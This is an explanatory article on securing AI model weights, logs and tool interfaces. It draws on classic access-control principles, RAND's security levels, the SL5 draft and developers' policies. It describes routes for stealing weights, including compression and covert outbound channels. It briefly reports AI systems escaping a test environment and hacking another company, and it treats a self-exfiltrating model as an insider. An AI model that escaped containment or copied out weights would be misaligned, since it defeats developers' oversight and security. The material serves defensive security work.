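# Access control for AI model weights, logs and tool interfaces

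## What is being protected, and who counts as an unauthorised reader?

Access control is the branch of computer security that governs who may read, change or use what a computer holds. In artificial intelligence, the most important things to protect are model weights, logs and tool interfaces. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Logs record what people and AI agents (programs in which a model plans and carries out tasks) have done with the model: prompts, answers, reasoning text, tool calls and system events. Tool interfaces connect a model or agent to other systems so that it can read their data or act on them.

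Much of the vocabulary for protecting model weights, logs and tool interfaces is about fifty years old. It comes from engineers who had to let people who did not trust one another share a computer. They also warned that security added to a finished system rarely works. Whether that warning holds for AI depends partly on what they were claiming, and they treated two different faults as one.

### Weights, logs and tool interfaces

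A model's weights are billions of numbers, stored in files that can reach terabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) argues that everything expensive about a model ends up in its weights: the data, the algorithmic improvements and the computing time. It cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs. The thief still needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but may be able to infer it from the weights. The thief also needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under $0.005 per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, the money that trained GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. Weights can also reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind them, as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*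 (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Nobody can undo the theft of model weights. An administrator can cancel a stolen password, but stolen weights run on any sufficiently powerful machine without anyone's approval. The developer cannot monitor the stolen copy, ban an abusive user or correct its faults. The copy keeps the refusals the model learned in training, but whoever holds the weights can remove them. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls such safeguards "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. He was discussing models whose developers publish the weights deliberately, but the same applies to stolen copies.

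Some older kinds of secret could be replaced after a theft. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), the source of most of the terms below, gives the example of a tactical plan. If its owners know that the enemy has read it, they may be able to draw up another, which makes the stolen version worthless. A developer can also train a new model, but the stolen one will still work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. A stolen model should therefore lose commercial value fairly quickly, though this is little comfort if the worry is misuse. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company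 Mistral in 2024.

Hardly anyone needs to read a model's weights, because users only want its answers. Logs are harder to restrict, because people keep them in order to read them. A log holds whatever users typed, which in a company may include source code, contracts or patient records, and whatever the model and its tools returned. It may also hold the reasoning text that a model writes before answering, which is useful to competitors. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue it. Security researchers at Xint say they used the flaw to move reasoning traces between models. This could make it cheaper to distil a rival, meaning to train a new model on the output of an existing one, though that is conjecture.

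Saltzer and Schroeder mention traffic analysis, in which an intruder who cannot read the text still infers some of its content from the pattern of use. A list of which tools an agent called, and when, would be enough for this.

A tool interface stores little data itself, but it gives an AI agent access to other systems, such as a mailbox, a customer database or a code repository. Many AI applications make these connections through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard published in November 2024. Someone who gains control of a connection can read whatever the agent is allowed to read, and can often act as the agent too. The connections also depend on credentials, which are strings that one program uses to prove its identity to another. Anyone who steals a credential can use it to enter any system that accepts it.

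### The readers

Saltzer and Schroeder define access as unauthorised when it goes against the wishes of the person who controls the information. The definition doesn't depend on the reader's motive or on whether the software restricted access, so a reader can be unauthorised even if the system let them in. This matters for most of the readers below.

Outside intruders are the most familiar unauthorised readers. Fireworks AI, which supplies AI systems and infrastructure to more than 10,000 customers, discovered a breach on 6 October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators attributed it to a financially motivated criminal group that took billing information and credentials. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the intruders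 used the company's own internal credentials and in some cases reached datasets and partly built models; with those credentials, they looked like staff to the system.

States are more capable outsiders. Anthropic admitted in August 2026 that its security was insufficient against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques and against sophisticated insiders, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

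Insiders, meaning employees and contractors, start with legitimate access to some of what is being protected. They can leak it without being spies. For example, an engineer might explain too much of a training method in a conference talk, with the same result as a theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts, who rated human and organisational routes of this kind as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability. This finding concerns know-how, which people can pass on in conversation. They could also pass on a damaging line from a log this way, but not terabytes of weights.

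Attackers can use a supplier's access to reach its customers' systems. On 23 October criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day they reached those machines through the provider and ran their own program on them. Greig adds that Notion, which sells digital workspaces, announced that the Fireworks breaches had affected some of its customers. Those customers depended on the security of Fireworks and its suppliers, whether or not they had heard of these companies.

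The original worry was other customers on a shared machine. Saltzer and Schroeder say the biggest complication of a shared computer is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user, and they treat every mechanism that users share as a possible path between them. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), an expert panel's report for the US Air Force, describes major flaws in the Honeywell 6000 series operating system that let any user allowed to write programs subvert its controls. Anyone who rents part of a machine in a data centre today is in a similar position.

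AI agents are a newer kind of unauthorised reader. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). An agent can also be an unauthorised reader without breaking out of anything. It may use a credential that somebody left within reach, or an outsider may trick it into reading on the outsider's behalf, a pattern known as the confused deputy. In both cases, each individual request can look valid to the system that receives it.

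### Checking a request

Saltzer and Schroeder picture protection as a wall around each object, with a guard at the door. The guard needs to know who is asking for access and what that party may do. Authentication establishes the party's identity, and authorisation grants it access. In their airline example, a reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for people whose names the agent can supply, and a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for a flight. The system recognises both as genuine employees, but only the boarding agent is authorised to print the list.

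Authentication checks the requester's credentials against what the guard has on record, so stolen credentials defeat it. How much an intruder can then reach depends on authorisation, and two of the paper's design principles help to limit it. One is least privilege, which means giving every program and user only the privileges the job requires, so that an accident or theft does less damage. Applying it requires specifying in advance what the job requires, which is harder for an agent that plans its own steps than for a reservation clerk.

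Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to list someone who should have access, that person will soon complain. If the system instead admits everyone except those on an exclusion list, forgetting to list someone lets that person in, and normal use may never reveal the mistake.

Neither principle helps if a request can bypass the access check. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It also discourages the common shortcut of relying on an earlier check, since somebody may have withdrawn the user's permission in the meantime. Saltzer and Schroeder regarded complete mediation as the main foundation of a protection system. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design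 Principles*, judged that it had "failed to thrive", while least privilege had become a staple of security practice.

The reference monitor turns complete mediation into something an engineer can build and test. In Anderson's report it is the idea that every reference a program makes to data, to a device or to another program goes through a comparison with a list of what the user behind that program may do. One can draw the list as a table, with users and programs down the side, the things they might reach along the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. A mechanism that implements the idea must meet three conditions:

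- It must always be invoked.
- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure.

The other two conditions can't be relied on without the last one. Unless somebody can examine the whole mechanism, nobody knows whether it is always invoked.

The panel applied the conditions to the Honeywell 635 computer and its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference check. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the operating system is counted as the monitor, it and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. As evidence that the system was open to tampering, Anderson cited only the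 many successful attempts to penetrate it.

### Late security and incomplete security

Even a perfect reference monitor would not make a system secure by itself because, as Anderson says, the concept presupposes reliable authentication, physical protection of the site and its terminals, protected communications and working hardware. A security architecture is the plan for providing these and making them work together. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines it as a plan and set of principles covering the security services that users need, the components that will supply them, and how well those components must perform against the expected threats. A complete architecture covers administration, personnel, physical sites, computers, communications and stray electromagnetic signals, and it deals with accidents as well as attackers. For an AI developer, this means stating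 the threats, the identities of people and agents, the keys, the points where access is checked, and who is responsible for each.

A standard that specifies one mechanism covers much less. Secure Sockets Layer, which Shirey also describes, encrypts traffic between a web browser and a server and can establish the identity of each to the other. An operator could follow it fully and still leave the log database open to every employee, because the database is outside the standard's scope. The danger is that people mistake compliance with such a standard for the security of the whole system. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, warn that isolated controls create false confidence, since an attacker can go around a strong defence in one place. Several of them work for a company that sells security assessments and could gain from broader standards, an interest they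 disclose, but Anderson had already made the same point.

A separate fault is that a control can come late, when people already use the system it is meant to protect. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly within a year, but only 37% had a process for evaluating the security of AI tools before deployment. At the other organisations, any such evaluation will come after deployment.

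Anderson's classic argument against adding security late is that, without security in the design from the start, there is little chance of achieving it "by retrofit". But the reasons given are that existing operating systems followed no unified set of security principles and that local patches could not make up for this, which is a complaint about incompleteness rather than lateness. The panel's evidence was that every known attempt by hired penetration teams had succeeded, including attempts on systems modified for security. Those modifications were apparently both late and piecemeal, so their failure cannot show which fault was to blame.

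The report also describes a case where adding security late might work. The panel thought a secure query system could be added to an existing Honeywell machine, provided that its reference mechanism checked every access to the database and that users could do nothing on the machine except send queries. The remaining risk was a hidden trapdoor in the underlying software. Considering security from the start doesn't guarantee it, though. Saltzer and Schroeder observe that even systems built with security as an important objective contain flaws that let people bypass the controls.

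The claim to test is that controls added to a system already in use fail when they are not part of a full security architecture, which is narrower than the claim that late security fails. For AI weights, logs and tool interfaces, the questions are whether such controls fail and whether the timing or the missing architecture is the cause. Cases with both faults cannot separate the two causes, so the useful cases are late controls that belong to a full architecture and early controls that belong to none. The distinction matters in practice because a developer can still write an architecture for a system already in use, but cannot go back and add the controls earlier.

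## How are model weights kept from intruders and insiders?

Computers must read a model's weights whenever the model runs, so a developer can't keep them locked away. Training repeatedly changes the weights, researchers run experiments on them, and answering each customer request requires reading them again. Protecting weights therefore means limiting which programs and people can read them at each stage, and how much anyone can copy out.

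### From training to serving

Most of the controls below come from RAND's list of what a developer would need to protect its weights from criminal gangs and its own employees.

At the start of training, the weights are usually random numbers in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of a model's arithmetic. The training program adjusts them many times and regularly saves copies, called checkpoints, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. Anyone who steals a late checkpoint has most of the finished model. The training program has to read the weights, and on ordinary hardware the machine's operating system and administrators can read them too. If the developer rents the machine, the administrators may include the cloud provider's staff. RAND recommends that machines holding weights not run less-secure software or serve other organisations, which rules out the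 usual arrangement in a commercial cloud.

The developer can encrypt each checkpoint as it saves it. An intruder who copies the encrypted file can't use it without the decryption key, so the key needs protection too. RAND recommends 256-bit encryption, with the keys in a key management system, a service that keeps them out of readable files. For the most demanding cases, it also recommends having no way to recover a lost key, because an attacker could use the recovery procedure too. However, a developer that lost its key could then lose access to its own model. On most hardware, encryption also stops protecting the weights once a legitimate program has decrypted them to compute with them.

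These protections need to cover every copy of the weights, because an attacker who finds one on a badly protected server can ignore the others. RAND would allow separate copies for training, research and production, in a small number of centrally managed places, but would not let researchers make their own.

Role-based permission means that a person's access depends on their job. In its simplest form, the developer defines a few roles, such as engineering and human resources, and applies least privilege to each. RAND thinks insiders call for limits on numbers as well:

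- at most 100 people who can run their own code on the weights, with a cap on the output they receive;
- at most 50 who can work with the weights directly on an isolated network;
- at most 20 who can make copies.

All permissions are temporary. Staff must also confirm sensitive actions with a hardware security key, a small physical device, and confirm again if more than about a minute has passed. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some said that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

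Even these people shouldn't be able to open the file and read it. Researchers can instead work through functions that the security team has reviewed, sending in text or training signals and getting results back while the weights stay where they are. The review has to be strict, because even a function that returns only one weight at a time would let a researcher copy the whole model by calling it repeatedly. Alternatively, researchers can run any code they like on a machine whose total output is capped far below the size of the model, or work freely in a room whose computers have no outside connection, provided that no electronic devices go in or out.

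RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) gives its users full access to the weights, so it fits none of these arrangements. A developer that adopts the rule early can build its tools to comply, but one that adopts it late will have to grant exceptions or rewrite tools its researchers already depend on.

Requiring two people to approve an action protects against a lone insider, and against an outsider who has taken over one insider's account. RAND recommends this for every change to sensitive code. Copying the full weights, for example to a new data centre, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. These rules fail if people can bypass them. RAND warns about "force submit" features that skip approval, and about people editing files directly instead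 of through the tool that requires it. The long-standing principle of complete mediation, which requires every access to be checked, applies to a company's own engineers too.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the most heavily protected models, suggests enforcing two-person approval with cryptography. Each approver can hold part of a key, so that neither can carry out the operation alone, regardless of the software settings. The two approvers could still conspire. To make this harder, the US government guidance that the draft builds on suggests rotating who serves as an approver.

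Letting people run programs of their own choice on the weights is dangerous, since a few lines of code are enough to copy a file. Signed code addresses this. The developer tests a program and then attaches a cryptographic signature to it, and the machine runs only programs with a valid signature. If an engineer changes the program afterwards, the signature becomes invalid. The method depends on the quality of the testing, and Thiergart and colleagues point out that an attacker may also be able to combine individually harmless operations into a sequence that leaks data. The signing system therefore has to control the order of operations too, or use larger blocks of code that someone has checked as a whole.

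To serve customers, the developer loads copies of the weights onto machines that can receive requests from the internet. The serving program reads the weights for every token it produces, but customers should only be able to send text and receive the output. RAND also says that no third-party service should have access to the weights. A serving machine is harder to isolate than a research machine because it must accept requests from outside the company. Its outputs also reveal something about the model, and a customer who collects enough of them can train an imitation.

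Screening is one safeguard against insiders who have a good reason to be near the weights. RAND recommends background checks for all employees, and extensive screening every six months for those who can reach the weights or other sensitive systems. Screening may well find debts or a false CV, but spies can also recruit people who have neither. They can hide whom they work for and fit their story to the target, for example by telling an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that a leak would slow it down. Intelligence agencies can also train candidates before they apply. Colleagues sometimes notice a problem, but apparently not in most cases. People had seen worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases that led to convictions for taking data from an employer, according to a US Department of Defense report cited by RAND.

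### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND drew up these measures after working out how someone might steal weights. It combined published cases with interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at leading AI companies. The result was a list of 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code;
- using stolen or cracked credentials;
- undermining the access control system;
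- going around the access control system, for instance through a forgotten copy;
- attacks specific to AI, such as imitating a model from its answers;
- reaching isolated networks, or picking up the signals that equipment gives off;
- physical entry, from a planted device to a military takeover;
- compromising suppliers;
- recruiting, extorting or planting people.

Attackers had already used the vast majority of these routes against real systems, although not necessarily to steal AI models. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

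The experts scored each route from 1 to 5 for each of five classes of attacker, based on how likely a single operation using that route was to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. The published scores are rough summaries of opinion, and they understate the danger from a persistent attacker because they describe single operations. For example, a route that works one time in twenty has about a 64% chance of working at least once in twenty independent attempts. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but agreed much less about spies, break-ins and compromised suppliers, where public evidence is thinner.

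Eight of the routes seemed infeasible for criminals and other less capable attackers but feasible for states. A company could therefore defend itself well against every attacker it has faced and still be vulnerable to an intelligence agency through those eight routes. For this reason, RAND defines each of its five security levels by the attacker that a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds for weights |
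|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Basic encryption, access for relevant groups of staff only, a record of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Storage on servers only, keys in a key management system, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and insiders | No direct reading of weights, caps on the number of people with access, approval by several people |
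| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies, some of which can mount more than 100 a year | Limits built into hardware, and computation inside protected memory |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network and supervised access for everyone |

RAND generally placed a measure at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the route it blocks. The jump from SL2 to SL3 is especially important because SL2 does not cover insiders, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

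The levels also differ in how many independent layers of security they require, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 25% at SL3, about 6% at SL4 and about 0.4% at SL5. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator's account can switch off all eight, an attacker only needs to steal that account.

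RAND based the levels on expert judgement and didn't test them by attacking systems built to them. That judgement is less reliable at the higher levels. Some experts thought SL3 would be enough against everyone, while others said no system could significantly hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", and it described its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

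They cover staff, buildings, suppliers and management as well as software, but they don't include a design that shows where each system sits and what may pass between systems. Thiergart and colleagues supply part of that design for SL5.

### The SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded a year earlier, published version 0.1 of its draft in March 2026. Its technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from AI developers and specialists from government. The acknowledgments list senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, but being listed doesn't imply endorsement.

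Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. The attacker can spend years and up to $1 billion, and can use access that its government has built up over decades. Their draft is meant mainly for developers close to automating AI research. They argue that by that stage, a model's value comes increasingly from the research it does inside the company and less from paying customers. Besides the weights, the draft covers research that would help a rival build a similar model, and it aims to prevent sabotage as well as theft.

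All work on a protected model, including training, research and internal use, takes place on an air-gapped network, meaning one with no connection to any outside network. The network can span several sites joined by encrypted links. Each link uses at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

The weight enclaves are inside this network and hold every system that needs to read the weights directly. An enclave runs only tested and signed code, and nobody can type in a program and run it on the spot. Hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave in a given time, so even an attacker who controls everything inside it can't get the weights out quickly. Each enclave occupies a single site, and no network connects one enclave directly to another. If staff need to move more data than the limit allows, they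 carry it on encrypted storage devices.

An automated researcher's model would run inside the enclave and propose experiments, and the code for those experiments would run outside, in a confined environment with few privileges. The code wouldn't need full human review because it couldn't reach the weights. This separation would also give some protection against the model itself. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, though version 0.1 contains no measures specifically for that case.

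The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, wireless devices are banned, and shielding blocks radio signals that could leak information from computers. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Two authorised people must be present at all times.

Every position gets one of five sensitivity levels. Staff at all levels fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and at the top two levels the developer also interviews them and their referees. Only people at the highest level can enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least one of them must take part in any two-person approval involving the weights. Restrictions tighten with each level and include reporting foreign contacts, giving notice of travel and,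 for those with custody of the weights, limits on later employment.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough. A private company can't investigate people as a government can, and one of their main open questions is whether adequate vetting requires government help. They also don't know whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against such an attacker, even with several encryption devices. Another unsolved problem is how to screen incoming data for material designed to corrupt a model or take control of it. The draft omits some numbers, including the bandwidth limit, and doesn't settle whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. The security architecture is unfinished, but the draft states its assumptions more fully than a list of controls would.

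### What a developer can't add in a hurry

Version 0.1 covers only measures that take a long time to prepare, which Thiergart and colleagues claim developers can't retrofit at short notice. As far as possible, shielding has to be installed while the building is under construction. Some of the security features they want in accelerators must be designed in before the chip is manufactured, so a developer has to negotiate with the chipmaker years ahead. Vetting takes time and requires an organisation that knows how to do it.

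The task force therefore wants developers to start preparing now, so that by 2028 or 2029 they could activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. Until they did, their staff could keep working under looser rules.

This is a narrower claim than the old warning against adding security late. The draft gives good reasons why a developer couldn't build an SL5 facility in six months, but none of them shows that a facility would fail because a model was already in use when it opened. The plan itself depends on adding security late, since the developer would move the model into an enclave and change how staff work after they had already been using it, perhaps for years. The architecture has to come early, along with the buildings, chips and trained people it requires.

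The draft doesn't report a trial of such a switch, so it is unclear whether six months is realistic. A developer would have to find every existing copy of the weights and rebuild the tools that can't run in an enclave. It would also have to vet people who have already been reading the weights, and some of them might fail. Activating SL5 would not secure a copy that someone had already taken.

### Does isolation slow research too much?

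The main objection to these measures is that they slow research, which depends on trying things quickly. If every program that touches the weights needs testing and a signature, trying an idea might take a week instead of an afternoon. Training spread over several data centres suffers even more, because the sites constantly exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues concede that their rules may make such training infeasible. As a speculative workaround, they mention carrying updates between sites once a day on storage devices.

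Anthropic, a leading developer, shares the doubt. In May 2026, it wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. It added that powerful AI may arrive within that time. It still planned to finish the first phase of its study of the question, but had moved the deadline from May to the end of September to free people for more immediate security work.

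Most research doesn't need the weights themselves. RAND argues that better interfaces can greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity, because a researcher who only needs a model's answers loses little by being unable to read the file. Thiergart and colleagues apply the same idea to a whole network. Only systems that need direct access to the weights have to go into an enclave, and researchers can prototype fairly freely outside it. Systems that exchange a lot of data with the model can also go inside, where the bandwidth limit doesn't affect them.

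This seems right for experiments that need only a model's output. It is less convincing for interpretability, where researchers study the weights directly and keep writing new code to do so. It also doesn't solve the problem of training across several sites, or help a company that wants to sell access to the same model. The draft's network has no publicly accessible components, so a public service would need copies of the weights somewhere less secure. If those copies are as capable as the ones in the enclave, a thief will target them instead.

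It is unclear how much research would slow down. RAND's experts gave very different estimates of the cost of the stricter measures, and the draft gives no figure. A developer could measure the slowdown by having one research team work under enclave rules for a few months. Anthropic's roadmap includes something similar, a "mock secure research environment".

### What developers have promised

In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, a set of safeguards against misuse and theft that it introduced in May 2025. The policy mentions "noteworthy security controls" without listing them. Anthropic named a few in its 2025 announcement, including two-person authorisation for access to weights, restrictions on the software that staff computers can run, and limits on outbound bandwidth.

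For more dangerous models, the policy calls for security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". These include models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and models that could automate AI research. For the latter, the safeguards should prevent even the company's chief executive from getting around the rules. But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. Anthropic does commit to delaying further development if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last as long as necessary to make a strong case that the risk is contained.

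In its roadmap, Anthropic sets a nearer goal, aiming to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It doesn't publish the full list. It also says that its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the deadline for this one is months later, and the task force's target is 2028 or 2029.

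Other developers have made similar promises. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, counts 11 other companies with comparable frameworks. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommend RAND levels for specific capabilities, up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, requires stronger security controls once a model reaches its "High" capability level. It describes the controls by type, such as least-privilege access and independent audits.

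Legal requirements are less detailed. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of protection. In the European Union, the AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply. Signatories must specify which attackers their security is designed to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. This is close to the range of attackers that RAND assigns to SL3.

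Most of the public evidence about developers' current security comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic says in its roadmap that it hopes its weights will remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft. Its August 2026 admission about state hackers and sophisticated insiders puts it below SL4, and perhaps below SL3, which is also meant to stop insiders. RAND's 2024 report offers a less specific outside view. Many of the experts interviewed for it believed that organisations, including some outside frontier AI, had already put in place many of the measures it describes, especially at the lower levels, but RAND didn't grade individual companies.

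### Who checks

Outsiders can't easily judge a developer's defences, because publishing them in detail would help attackers. Someone else has to review them, and at Anthropic most of that review is internal. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, which describes its security measures and how well they work. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide whether the assessment is good enough. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve it.

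Anthropic promises an outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out so much that an independent researcher couldn't judge the conclusions. The reviewers can have no financial interest in the company. They see nearly everything, and their findings are public. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review at other times and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's record of changes to the policy. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures. It doesn't assess whether the results were good, so a developer with weak security could pass if it had written the required reports.

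The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks this leaves almost no meaningful commitment, since Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. GovAI is more forgiving because it prefers that a company be honest about its constraints than make promises it won't honour, but it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. An honest statement that a company can't promise SL4 is useful to the public, but it gives nobody a way to find out what security level the company has reached.

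The laws help only a little. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million under SB 53 if a developer fails to follow its published framework, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers under the AI Act and can ask more of them, but it has to decide what "adequate" means for each company.

US government rules for classified rooms call for an official to accredit each one, but the SL5 draft has the developer's own chief security officer or site manager do it. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

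## How much of a model can leave through channels that must stay open?

A model that answers questions has to send data out, and the connection that carries its answers could also carry its weights. Permission checks can't prevent this, because the serving program needs permission both to read the weights and to send text to customers, and an intruder who controls the program gets both permissions. The developer can still limit how fast data leaves and check the answers for hidden data, but neither measure stops customers from learning what the answers reveal about the model.

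### Limits on outbound data

An outbound bandwidth limit caps how much data can leave a protected zone in a given time. It applies to everyone, so it still works against an intruder with valid credentials. Its strength comes from the size of the weights:

time to copy = size of the weights in bits ÷ (compression factor × usable bits per second)

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 8 × 10^12 bits, which would take about 93 days to send over a 1 megabit per second connection. If an intruder used the whole connection, customers would lose service and complain. If the intruder can use only 1% of it unnoticed, copying takes about 25 years. Compressing the weights tenfold first reduces these times to about nine days and two and a half years.

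One megabit per second is very little for a popular service. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a one-terabyte model whose servers send out a terabyte a day. That is about 93 megabits per second, enough to copy the weights in a day. The developer has to set the limit high enough to meet customer demand in the busiest hour, which leaves spare capacity the rest of the time.

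The limit has to apply to the combined output of all the servers. Rinberg and colleagues describe an intruder who controls 10,000 servers and sends a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server had its own limit of 1 megabit per second, the intruder could send out the whole trillion-weight model in about 13 minutes.

In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues describe a hardware limit on the data leaving each weight enclave. They assume that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and say that a developer needs other controls if they aren't. The assumption is reasonable for internal research, because the developer can remove the model's reasoning text before an answer leaves the enclave, or send out only a plan for a less capable model to carry out. It is much weaker for a public service, which may send out as much data in a day as the model contains.

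Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include limits on outbound network traffic, which the company called preliminary. Its report on the protections lists these limits among the measures against non-state attackers. Anthropic introduced the limits when it already had models in use. Such limits should be easier to add late than most controls, because they apply at the edge of the network and researchers can keep most of their tools. But the developer has to know about every connection that leads out.

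### How far compression shortens the theft

Developers compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed version still has to run quickly, and quality holds up only to about fourfold compression. A thief can accept a copy that doesn't work on arrival, if further training can repair it for much less than a new model would cost. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much further a thief could therefore compress a model.

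The researchers compressed two small open models from Alibaba's Qwen family, retrained them briefly and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. The size reductions below are relative to 16 bits per weight.

| Model | Bits per weight | Size reduction | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | none | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
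| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | none | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.52 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 14-fold compression. Repairing the compressed model took a billion tokens of training, about 0.01% of what Alibaba had used to train the original. A model with random weights learned nothing useful from the same training, so the compressed weights must have kept most of the original's knowledge.

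The larger model lost 22 points at 11-fold compression, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's summary of "minimal trade-offs" at 16- to 100-fold compression. That model received only a twentieth as much repair training, so more training might have recovered some of those points. At 5-fold and 7-fold compression, the new method also did about as well as an existing one designed for running models.

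Brown and colleagues suspect that bigger models are easier to compress, which would matter because the models worth stealing are hundreds of times bigger than these. Their evidence is the average error between the original and compressed weights. By that measure, Meta's Llama-3-70B could shrink 160-fold with little damage. They didn't test whether the compressed model could still answer questions, so the result is concerning but doesn't yet demonstrate an attack.

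They then estimated how long a theft would take from a service the size of ChatGPT. The model has 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, and the intruder controls the server but has to send everything out over the network. To do so, the intruder runs 200,000 fake customer accounts and hides stolen data in a tenth of what they receive. The times depend heavily on what the service normally sends to each user. Their formula and estimates give the following results:

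| Each user's daily output | Original weights | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | about 16 years | about 6 months |
| The same, plus one image | about 4 months | under 4 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of audio | about 6 days | about 4 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | under 4 hours | about 7 minutes |

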